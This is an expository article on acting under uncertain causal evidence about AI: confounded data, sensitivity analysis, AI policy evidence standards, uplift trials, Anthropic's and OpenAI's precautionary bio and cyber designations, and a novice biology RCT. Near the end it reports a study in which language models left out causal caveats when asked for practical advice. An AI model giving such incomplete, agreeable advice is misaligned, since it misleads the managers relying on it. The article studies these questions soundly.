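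The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, whose research with Richard Doll had linked smoking to lung cancer, discussed the same problem in a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*. He listed nine things to consider when judging whether an association is causal, including its strength, its consistency across studies and whether the exposure came before the disease. But he thought people should sometimes act before this question is settled. He argued that all scientific work is incomplete, and that this doesn't entitle anyone to ignore what they already know.

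Hill wanted the standard of evidence to vary with the action. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, and replace an industrial oil that might cause cancer on fair evidence. He would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy. In terms of the formula, replacing an oil that turns out to be harmless does little damage, so the threshold for replacing it is low.

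### When a biased estimate leads to the right decision

The same idea applies to estimates of benefit. A buyer who only needs to know whether an effect exceeds a minimum can tolerate an error that leaves the estimate on the correct side of that minimum. *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2025) shows when confounded data lead to better decisions than a smaller experiment.

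Suppose a school district should buy an AI tutor if it raises test scores by at least two points, and the true effect is five points. A small trial gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of three points. An estimate from a large usage log has a standard error of one point but may be confounded. The table shows how often each source would lead to the wrong decision, assuming random errors follow a bell curve.

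| Source | Average estimate | Standard error | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 5 | 3 | 16% |
| Log that is 1 point too low | 4 | 1 | 2% |
| Log that is 4 points too low | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Log that is 2 points too high | 7 | 1 | Almost zero |

In general, let m be the true effect minus the threshold, and b the true effect minus the average estimate from the log. Let γ be the variance of the log's estimate divided by the variance of the trial's. Fernández-Loría and Provost prove that the log leads to fewer wrong decisions if

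b/m < 1 − √γ.

Here m is 3 and √γ is 1/3, so the log does better than the trial unless its estimate is at least two points too low. Collecting more records would help in the second row, because the estimate would settle near 4, above the threshold. In the third row, more records would only make the district more certain of the wrong answer.

The last row shows that bias can even help, by pushing the estimate further toward the correct side. But whether it helps depends on the tutor's real effect. If that effect were one point, a district relying on a log that was two points too high would buy the tutor 84% of the time. Microsoft's opt-in data had this kind of error, overstating the feature's effect on its targeted outcome by 11 points.

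The theorem therefore shows how a biased estimate can be good enough to act on, but the district can't tell whether its own log is good enough without some idea of the direction and size of the bias.

Fernández-Loría and Provost also tested how often confounded data are good enough for deciding who should receive a treatment. They added hidden confounding to 7,700 simulated datasets from a causal inference competition. Models trained on 4,000 confounded records often did at least as well as models trained on smaller experiments, provided the confounding wasn't extreme. When the confounding was strong enough to cancel out the average effect, and the experiment was equally large, the model trained on confounded data did at least as well in only 1.2% of datasets.

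The simulation favored confounded data in one respect, because the researchers created the confounding by adding the same amount to the outcome of every treated person in a dataset. Real confounding may be worse for some people than for others, which could change who appears to benefit most.

The researchers also tried a more realistic case, using data from an advertising experiment with nearly 14 million people. Seeing an ad raised the share who visited the advertiser's website by 1.03 percentage points. They deleted selected records so that people who were already likely to visit seemed to have been shown the ad more often. A simple comparison of the remaining records gave an effect of 4.08 points, about four times the true effect. Yet a model trained on the distorted data was generally better at choosing whom to target than one trained on a clean experiment with 50,000 people. The clean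 experiment was better for targeting only a small fraction of users, and it gave a much more accurate estimate of the average effect.

As with the Microsoft data, a company may still be able to use a confounded log to decide who should get an AI assistant first. Using the same log to decide whether to buy the assistant at all would be riskier, because an error that is the same for everyone leaves the ranking unchanged but can move the estimated average benefit across the threshold for buying. Fernández-Loría and Provost add that their mathematical results cover yes-or-no choices and don't directly apply to decisions such as setting a price.

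### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

A sensitivity analysis shows how large an error would reverse the decision. The reader can then judge whether an error that large is plausible, whereas worst-case bounds allow for anything the data don't exclude.

Suppose support staff who use an AI assistant resolve 80% of customer requests, and staff who don't use it resolve 70%. Suppose also that the company should buy the assistant for everyone if it raises the resolution rate by at least four percentage points. Buying it would then be the wrong choice only if hidden confounding accounted for more than six of the ten points between the two groups.

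Experience might be the confounder, if experienced staff resolve more requests and are also more likely to use the assistant. If experience helps equally with and without the assistant, then

bias = (effect of experience on the share resolved) × (difference in the share of experienced staff).

| Extra requests that experienced staff resolve | Difference in the share of experienced staff that would cause a six-point bias |
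|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 60 percentage points |
| 20 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| 30 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

In the second row, experience would reverse the decision if, say, more than 65% of the assistant's users were experienced and only 35% of other staff were. A manager may know that the two groups differ less than that, or can check personnel records. Comparing the hidden confounder with one the company has measured also helps. If day shifts account for half a point of the difference, a hidden factor would have to be 12 times as important to reverse the decision.

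Fernández-Loría and Provost did a similar analysis for the advertising data. They assumed that an ad costs one cent and an extra visit brings in 49 cents, so an ad pays for itself if it raises a person's chance of visiting by about two percentage points. They found that using the confounded model would be profitable as long as confounding accounted for no more than 86% of the estimated effect. The actual figure was 65%, so the company could profitably use the model even though most of the estimated effect came from confounding.

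They knew the 65% only because the data came from an experiment. Without one, an analyst would have to argue that 86% was implausible. Their analysis also assumes that confounding inflates every effect by the same proportion, which rules out an ad that has no effect or drives people away. A sensitivity analysis can show that a decision is fragile, but a reassuring result is only as reliable as the assumption about the form of the confounding.

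### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same problem when they consider regulating AI, and they often disagree first about how strong the evidence must be. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that the state's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, respond that setting the standard too high leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks.

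They mainly argue that the available evidence isn't a fair sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and much AI research comes from those companies or from academics with ties to them. Researchers study what is easy to measure, which leaves out many effects on society. Data on past events are also a poor guide to unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. Even if the chance of disaster had been 5% per flight, nine successes in a row would have been more likely than not.

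Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, the year of Hill's lecture, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that people who ask for better evidence about AI are wrong. Casper and colleagues warn against treating those people as a single group.

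One article that Casper and colleagues criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. Bommasani and colleagues want a high standard of evidence for any risk used to justify "highly committal policy". They also want policy to help produce that evidence, and call for evaluations, red-teaming, incident reports and a registry. Casper and colleagues agree with these aims but say the article is too vague about what regulators should do.

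The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on certain uses, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

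The threshold formula supports this distinction. If a registration rule is unnecessary, the loss is the time some companies spent filling in forms, so L_hold is small, and even a small chance that the information will prevent serious harm can justify the rule. The argument is weaker for more expensive proposals, such as an outside risk assessment of every advanced model. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already promised to do risk assessments, but smaller companies may find the cost harder to bear.

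Bommasani and colleagues are right that a burdensome, irreversible policy needs stronger evidence than a less burdensome one if both would prevent the same harm. But governments would be mistaken to apply this rule without considering the harm. If a policy is ten times as burdensome, and failing to act when it is needed would also do ten times as much harm, the evidence threshold stays the same. A government that waits for proof of harm may not get it until the disaster it hopes to prevent has happened.

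A more basic objection is that nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented disaster. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most things people can) aren't meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 20% and the threshold is 5%, the formula doesn't settle the decision, though it still shows what the disagreement is about. It can settle the decision if all the reasonable estimates are on the same side of the threshold. The objection also applies to those who would release the system, since they have no better grounds for claiming that the probability is below 5%.

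### Is it worth waiting for a trial?

People who insist on causal evidence can argue that a developer should run an uplift trial before deciding. In July and August 2025, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had worked on such studies (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of which looked at worst-case misuse. The experts' experience suggests that running a trial is often slower and less conclusive than it sounds.

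Rigorous studies of long tasks can take months or years, and the model may change during that time. One expert found that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. Another expected control groups to cheat much more often than in drug trials. Users also get better at working with AI, so a study today may underestimate what people could do with the same model two years after its release.

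Researchers who study misuse can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals as substitutes. They also have to restrict participants to a few ways of causing harm, and one expert warned that finding no uplift for one method doesn't mean there is none for others. The median study had 110 participants. If that many people are split into two equal groups and 20% of each group succeed, the margin of error for the difference is about 15 percentage points, so a finding of "no difference" wouldn't rule out a large effect.

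Only one of the interviewees worked at an AI company, and many company studies are secret, so the best-funded trials may avoid some of these problems. Paskov and colleagues still consider such studies a valuable source of causal evidence, but they warn that weak or poorly documented ones can create false confidence or lead to unnecessary restrictions. They recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs. They also suggest adding forecasts, scenarios and methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty if the question changes faster than researchers can study it.

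Whether to wait for a trial depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be. The system with a 7.5% probability of harm exceeds the 5% threshold, so without more information the developer holds it back, at an expected loss of 0.92 × L_hold. Suppose a trial would detect 80% of harmful systems and raise a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones. If the trial finds no harm, the probability of harm falls to 1.8% and the developer can release the system. The trial reduces the expected loss to about 0.38 × L_hold, so it is worth up to 0.55 × L_hold if its results arrive immediately.

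Delay reduces the trial's value. If the system will be obsolete in a year, and its benefits and harms would be spread evenly over that year, a three-month trial is worth about 0.41 × L_hold and a nine-month trial about 0.14 × L_hold. A trial that takes a year is worth nothing for this decision, although it may help with the next model.

Even a quick trial is not worth running if it is too weak to change the decision. Suppose a trial tests only one method of attack, so it detects 30% of harmful systems and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. A reassuring result would lower the probability of harm from 7.5% to 5.7%, which is still above the threshold, so the developer would hold the system back whatever the trial found.

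The calculation changes if the developer would otherwise release the system. Without the warning sign, the probability of harm is the original 2%, and releasing the system has an expected loss of 0.38 × L_hold. Delaying release for three months to run the better trial would have almost the same expected loss, because the benefits lost during the wait cancel out the value of the result. Releasing the system during the trial would reduce the expected loss to about 0.23 × L_hold. This works only if the developer can withdraw the system later, which isn't possible once people have downloaded its weights.

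Random assignment in an experiment can also give some participants a worse option than the existing data would have recommended. Fernández-Loría and Provost calculated how many later decisions an experiment must improve to make up for this. Among datasets where the choice wasn't already clear, the number was typically about 30 per participant when confounding inflated or reduced the average effect by half. An experiment with 4,000 people would then be worthwhile only if its results guided decisions for more than about 120,000 others. That is easy to achieve for a popular chatbot, but not for software used in one hospital ward.

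## What evidence do developers and regulators act on now?

In May 2025, Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and theft to Claude Opus 4 without conclusive evidence that the model needed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out.

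The policy covered this situation. As Anthropic explained in its announcement, a model needed the stricter protections if it had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet established that it was far enough below. If the company was unsure, it therefore had to use the stricter protections, and it needed evidence that the model was safe enough only to use lighter ones.

### What lay behind the precautions

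Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a small trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the control group an average score of 25%, compared with 63% for people who had Opus 4. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a score up to 2.8 times the control group's would keep risk acceptable, and that five times would mean significant additional risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53.

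Opus 4 was therefore just within the acceptable range. If the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have reached 2.8. With so few participants, a difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance, and Anthropic concluded the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The trial measured an effect on written plans, if the groups were alike to begin with. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but doesn't describe it as randomized. Any effect on real attacks had to be inferred from the plans. All participants made critical errors in their plans, and Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know how uplift in such a test translates into real-world uplift.

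Anthropic also had reasons for using the protections that didn't depend on how dangerous Opus 4 was. It wanted them in place before a model clearly needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. The burden was also fairly small. Filters blocked a narrow range of content about weapons, moderately increased computing costs, and raised some false alarms. When an unnecessary safeguard does little harm, weak evidence of danger can be enough to justify it.

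OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. It treated the system as "High" for biological and chemical risk, a level it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this. It argued that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several improvements could together push a model over it even if each looked minor.

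ChatGPT agent's results were mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments, it did no better than OpenAI's earlier models. On 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it had the highest score of the OpenAI models tested but fell short of the median expert's 42%. It improved most clearly on tasks that involve combining many sources. SecureBio, an organization that tests AI systems' knowledge of biology, gave it ten difficult questions that require searching the literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3 model.

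SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, so these ten can't show how much better the new system is overall. If SecureBio used the same runs to choose the questions and to calculate o3's score, that score is also too low, for the same reason that the best of 27 leaderboard variants scores too high.

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version without safeguards. They saw the most potential for graduate students and for researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the system made mistakes that could delay even semi-experienced people by months. The experts' judgments were therefore least alarming about novices, the group that matters most for the designation because its threshold concerns them.

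This evidence wouldn't support a claim that ChatGPT agent makes attacks more likely, and OpenAI didn't make that claim. It activated safeguards, which included refusing suspicious requests and sending others to experts for review (Fortune, 2025). In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. That praise is reasonable for safeguards like these, but the same evidence would be a much weaker reason to keep the whole product off the market, because legitimate users would then lose everything it offers.

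### When a precaution becomes a default or a finding

In August 2025, OpenAI applied the biological designation to GPT-5's reasoning model in almost the same words. When it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI no longer argued the point at length and treated the model as High in biology "like other recent models". A precaution can easily become permanent this way. Once the safeguards exist, a company has little reason to pay for a study that might show they are unnecessary, even though some researchers will keep triggering false alarms.

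GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company again lacked definitive evidence and acted because it couldn't rule out that the model reached the threshold. But chief executive Sam Altman posted that it was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). An insurer who read only his post would think OpenAI had found that the model reached the threshold, when the company had only been unable to rule it out.

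OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a finding properly replacing a precaution. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and by September it had confirmed that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI could settle this quickly partly because the Critical cyber level concerns what a model can do alone, and evaluators can establish that by watching the model succeed. The biological threshold concerns the help a model gives novices, and measuring that directly requires a controlled comparison of people, who need time to learn laboratory work.

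### A randomized trial in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

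The models in the trial had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. They included Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks, both among the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted as a precaution.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models reducing the chance of success by about three-quarters or making success more than two and a half times as likely.

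Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting 18.8% of people to succeed without language models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. If someone thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of such a doubling and a 70% chance of no effect, a statistically insignificant result should lower the 30% only to about 22%.

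Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is some evidence of a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, because low completion rates had weakened the planned one. They also caution against causal conclusions about individual tasks, since participants chose which tasks to attempt and had to finish some before starting others.

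The estimated benefit is smaller than the 2.53 in Anthropic's trial. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's is a ratio of scores for written plans and this one is a ratio of success rates in a laboratory. But one would expect such a gap if language models improve people's plans more than their ability to carry them out. In both groups, participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

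### Why the result says little about later models

This null result is too imprecise to show that the models available in mid-2025 were harmless, and it is even weaker evidence that later models are. The study estimated how the mid-2025 models affected novices who had received four hours of training in using them. Both the models and their users have changed since then.

How participants failed is another reason for caution. Many got stuck on molecular cloning, which required them to assemble pieces of DNA, and the language models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. For example, if novices using a language model succeed at the three steps of a process 70%, 15% and 60% of the time, about 6% complete it. If a later model raises only the middle figure to 45%, about 19% complete it. Improvement at the bottleneck can therefore triple the overall rate, and a trial in which the models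 were bad at that step would not predict the increase.

Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors of this kind, and say their estimate may not be suitable for "worst-case frontier risk". But other limitations suggest that a real attacker would face more difficulty than the participants did. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning work.

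The trial therefore doesn't show that the precautions Anthropic and OpenAI took were unnecessary. A developer who considered a tripling of novices' success unacceptable might be reassured about the tested models, because the interval for a typical task ends below a threefold increase. A developer concerned about a doubling would still have to decide under uncertainty. Both would need new evidence for a more capable model.

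### Arguing that a model is below a threshold

A developer that releases a model with lighter protections has to argue that the model has not reached a threshold. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. A dangerous model should pass a "rule-out" test, so failing it is evidence that a model is below the threshold. A "rule-in" test is harder and often involves human participants, and passing it is evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. The table shows some of the tests Anthropic used to decide whether its two models needed ASL-3 protections.

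| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with written plans | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | As above | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Concern if the model matches experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
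| Multiple-choice virology test | Concern at or above the expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2 protections, although both of its virology scores in the table fall between 50% and 80%, where Anthropic's own scheme calls for further evaluation. The company wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is a weaker claim than being below the rule-out threshold. The multiple-choice test didn't help because the previous model, Sonnet 3.7, had already outscored the experts.

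The case for Sonnet 4 depended mostly on the trial and on specialists from Deloitte, who found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. In the trial, Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, so the measured uplift may be too low. The sample was also small. Anthropic reports the two scores behind the uplift ratio as 42% ± 11% and 25% ± 13%. If these are 95% confidence intervals, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 3, a range that includes the 2.8 limit.

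Anthropic weighed several inconclusive tests together to conclude that Sonnet 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold. That conclusion may well be correct, and Sonnet 4's results were consistently less worrying than those for Opus 4. But a reader who sees only "below the ASL-3 threshold" can't tell how much the conclusion depends on judgment.

Anthropic also had to argue that Opus 4 didn't need the still stricter ASL-4 protections, meant for models that could substantially help state weapons programs. It did so largely by comparing Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7. On a test of creative biology, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, a difference within the margin of error. An outside expert questioned Opus 4 for two days and found no overall advance over its predecessor. Opus 4 was also clearly below the rule-out level on four of six computational biology tasks.

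A comparison with an older model is only as strong as the evidence that the older model was safe. It also becomes less reliable with each repetition, because small increases from one model to the next add up. Anthropic recognized this problem and didn't count the creative biology test as strong evidence. OpenAI based its argument about ChatGPT agent on the same concern, but used it as a reason for restrictions.

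To assess whether Opus 4 could automate AI research, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. All the researchers agreed that the model couldn't do the work of an entry-level colleague. Self-reports can be badly wrong, as programmers' estimates of their own speed were in METR's early trial. But it is probably easier to judge whether a model can replace a junior researcher than to notice a 20% change in one's own speed. Opus 4 also scored well below Anthropic's limits on most of the relevant tests.

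OpenAI sometimes words its arguments for release more confidently than its precautions. It described GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but wrote that it "does not reach High capability". About the model's successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote only that it couldn't rule out High capability. But in both cases, failing to find a dangerous ability gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

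The cybersecurity tests of ChatGPT agent show how strong such evidence can be. OpenAI had the system attack a simulated network like that of a small online shop. It failed both on its own and with a rough plan from OpenAI, but succeeded when given part of the solution code. The failure with a plan is more informative, since an attacker would usually have less help. Still, OpenAI ran each version of the test only 30 times, and a system that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 30 attempts in about one in five such tests. OpenAI noted that its cybersecurity results were likely to be lower bounds, so "we found no sign that it reaches High" would be a more accurate summary than "it does not reach High".

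### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives developers in the European Union a common standard for such arguments. It is the part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

For a full risk assessment, evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Chapter defines these terms as follows:

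- Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them.
- External validity means that evaluations are calibrated well enough for their results to serve as "a proxy for model behaviour" in other settings.
- Reproducibility is the "ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results using the same input data", methods, code and conditions.

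The Chapter defines internal validity more broadly than causal research usually does. It lists "controlling for confounding variables" as only one way to demonstrate internal validity, along with large samples and repeated runs, so a well-designed benchmark can meet the standard without estimating any effect on people. External validity concerns how the model behaves outside the test, so it does not establish what users do with the model's output. Uplift studies are permitted, as are question sets, red-teaming and simulations.

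Companies must still estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a rating such as "moderate" is acceptable, so they can use modeling and expert judgment to translate a test score into a level of risk. To allow for mistakes, the European Commission requires a safety margin that accounts for factors such as how far evaluators may have underestimated the model and how safeguards might fail. A company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable with this margin included. Like Anthropic's policy, the Chapter accepts non-causal evidence but requires the company to justify a release. It also invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

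The rules on "similarly safe or safer" models give benchmarks their most direct role. A company can compare a new model with a reference model that it already considers safe. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. On every relevant benchmark, whether of general abilities or of those that bear on the risk, its score is no higher than the reference model's, apart from "a negligible margin of error".
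3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but it must leave enough margin for measurement error. If the model qualifies, the company can skip independent outside evaluations and publish less about it.

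Benchmarks can show how swapping one model for the other changes the scores. They support the further conclusion that the swap doesn't increase harm only if they cover the abilities that matter. Two models that both score 98% on an easy test may differ greatly on harder work. Equal scores also don't rule out differences in price or ease of use. A cheaper or easier model can increase misuse by attracting more users, although checking the other two conditions might reveal such a difference.

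ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions, but outside testers found that it could do new things by combining sources. It probably wouldn't have qualified as similarly safe to o3, because it scored higher on other tests. But a model that matched an earlier one on every test could still have an ability like this that the tests missed. The third condition excludes only differences that the company knows about or has good reason to suspect, and the exemption removes the outside evaluation that might have revealed others.

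The Chapter requires a reference model to have gone through a full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Chapter's publication. This limits how much difference can build up over a series of comparisons. It is unclear from the wording whether a model that used the exemptions can later serve as a reference itself. If it can, a company could release a series of models that each look similar to the last but increasingly differ from the original reference model. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so companies don't yet know how strictly it will read these provisions.

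### Evaluation rules for US agencies

In the United States, some of the most concrete rules apply to the government's own use of AI. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes two memos that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI, it must test the system under realistic conditions. It must also write an assessment of the system's purpose, expected benefits and risks, have an independent reviewer in the agency look for gaps, and monitor the system after deployment. The memo on procurement requires contracts to let the agency do its own testing.

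Buyers aren't always free to test the AI products they license. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a license prohibiting any "test or review" of an AI product before it had the clause removed. A buyer who accepts such terms has to rely on the vendor's evaluations, whatever their quality.

An expected benefit is a causal claim, but none of the steps that Ho and colleagues list includes a comparison group. An agency could show in a realistic test that a system sorts benefit claims accurately and still not know whether people get decisions sooner or whether fewer decisions are wrong. Ho and colleagues want evaluations to depend on the level of risk and to include pilots and randomized trials. They argue that existing laws on government performance, evidence-based policy and procurement already give agencies this authority, so the main difficulties are funding the evaluations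 and keeping evaluators independent.

NIST's playbook for managing AI risks goes further, but it is voluntary. It distinguishes construct, internal and external validity and includes a warning about confounding, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) notes. The paper proposes requiring companies and public bodies to justify each consequential claim about a person. For example, an employer whose model accurately predicts how long people stay in a job would need separate evidence to claim that a low score means an applicant lacks diligence, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions.

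Mukundan and colleagues accept that a forecast can be valid without causal evidence, but they require such evidence for claims about what an intervention would change. By that standard, the employer could use the scores to plan how many people it will need to hire next year. But if it claimed that rejecting applicants with low scores would improve its workforce, it would need evidence about the effects of that hiring policy.

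The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some medical AI as devices, has longer experience with evidence from ordinary use. It defines "real-world evidence" as clinical evidence about a product's benefits or risks that comes from sources such as health records, insurance claims and registries. Under its guidance for device makers, the FDA considers whether the data are relevant and reliable enough for the particular regulatory question, and it doesn't restrict such evidence to randomized studies.

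Under this approach, a study like the one of the TREWS sepsis alert could be acceptable even without randomization. The maker would have to show that the records captured deaths and treatment times accurately, and that differences between calm and overwhelmed wards didn't explain the result. Even then, the maker could claim only that responding quickly to the alert helped patients, not that installing it did, because the alert was in use for every patient in the study.

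## How should a non-causal result be reported and followed up?

"Responding quickly to an alert helps patients" can easily become "buying the alert helps patients", especially when someone shortens a study to one sentence. Health researchers try to prevent this mistake by writing that a treatment is "associated with" an outcome. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, examined whether researchers are as cautious when they give advice.

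Reviewers assessed 1,170 non-randomized articles published between 2010 and 2019, 65 from each of 18 leading health journals. They rated how strongly the main finding in each abstract implied a causal effect. If the abstract also recommended an action, they rated how far the recommendation depended on a causal effect. Two reviewers rated each article independently, and a third decided the final rating.

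| Causal implication | Main finding (1,170 abstracts) | Recommendation (the 400 abstracts that made one) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Weak | 34.2% | 19.0% |
| Moderate | 33.2% | 42.8% |
| Strong | 18.7% | 33.0% |

In 44.5% of the 400 abstracts, the recommendation implied more causality than the finding. For example, an abstract might report that a diet is associated with fewer heart attacks and then advise doctors to prescribe it. The recommendation implied about as much causality as the finding in 40.3% of the abstracts, and less in 15.3%.

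Careful wording did little to prevent confusion. Nearly half the abstracts (45.7%) used a form of "associate" to link the exposure to the outcome, and only nine used "cause". But 26 of 47 reviewers thought "associate" on its own implies at least some causation. "Associate" was also the most common linking word in the 105 randomized trials that the team read for comparison, so readers can't tell from the word whether a study was designed to measure a causal effect.

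These ratings are subjective. The two independent reviewers gave the main finding the same score only 35% of the time. Haber and colleagues didn't assess the evidence behind the recommendations, so 44.5% isn't an error rate. They recommend that authors state their estimand, say whether it is causal, and explain which decision the study informs, and they advise journals against policing individual words.

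### Asking a language model for advice

The same mistake can happen when a manager asks a language model what to do about an evaluation. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six scenarios about companies that had adopted generative AI. In one, the time to write reports fell by 40% after adoption, but other improvements to the company's workflow could explain the drop.

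One version of each prompt asked for an academic examination of the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the other asked for management advice. Each model answered each version ten times, giving 480 answers. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with a causal conclusion, such as confounding or the lack of a control group.

| Model | Cautious answers, academic prompt | Cautious answers, practical prompt | Practical prompt, after a request to reconsider |
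|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Almost all the cautious practical answers came from one scenario, a question about how the company should judge another firm's experience. The other five were requests for help with a proposal or a plan, and only 1 of those 200 answers was cautious. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Okumura followed each practical answer with a one-sentence request to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships. The models could evidently identify the problem, but their answers rarely mentioned it without such a prompt.

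Only the academic prompts mentioned causes, so part of the gap between the academic and practical results may arise because models discuss causation when asked about it. All the prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded every answer, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of its grades by hand and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for one model's answers to the practical prompts.

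Managers who want help with a proposal usually don't ask about causation, so the result is still a practical warning. A separate request for rival explanations takes one sentence. Okumura goes further and suggests that one AI agent write the proposal and another check its causal claims, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Does the claim match the test?

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests that readers ask exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

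Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% of them correctly. If a model scores well, a developer might make any of three claims:

1. The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences.
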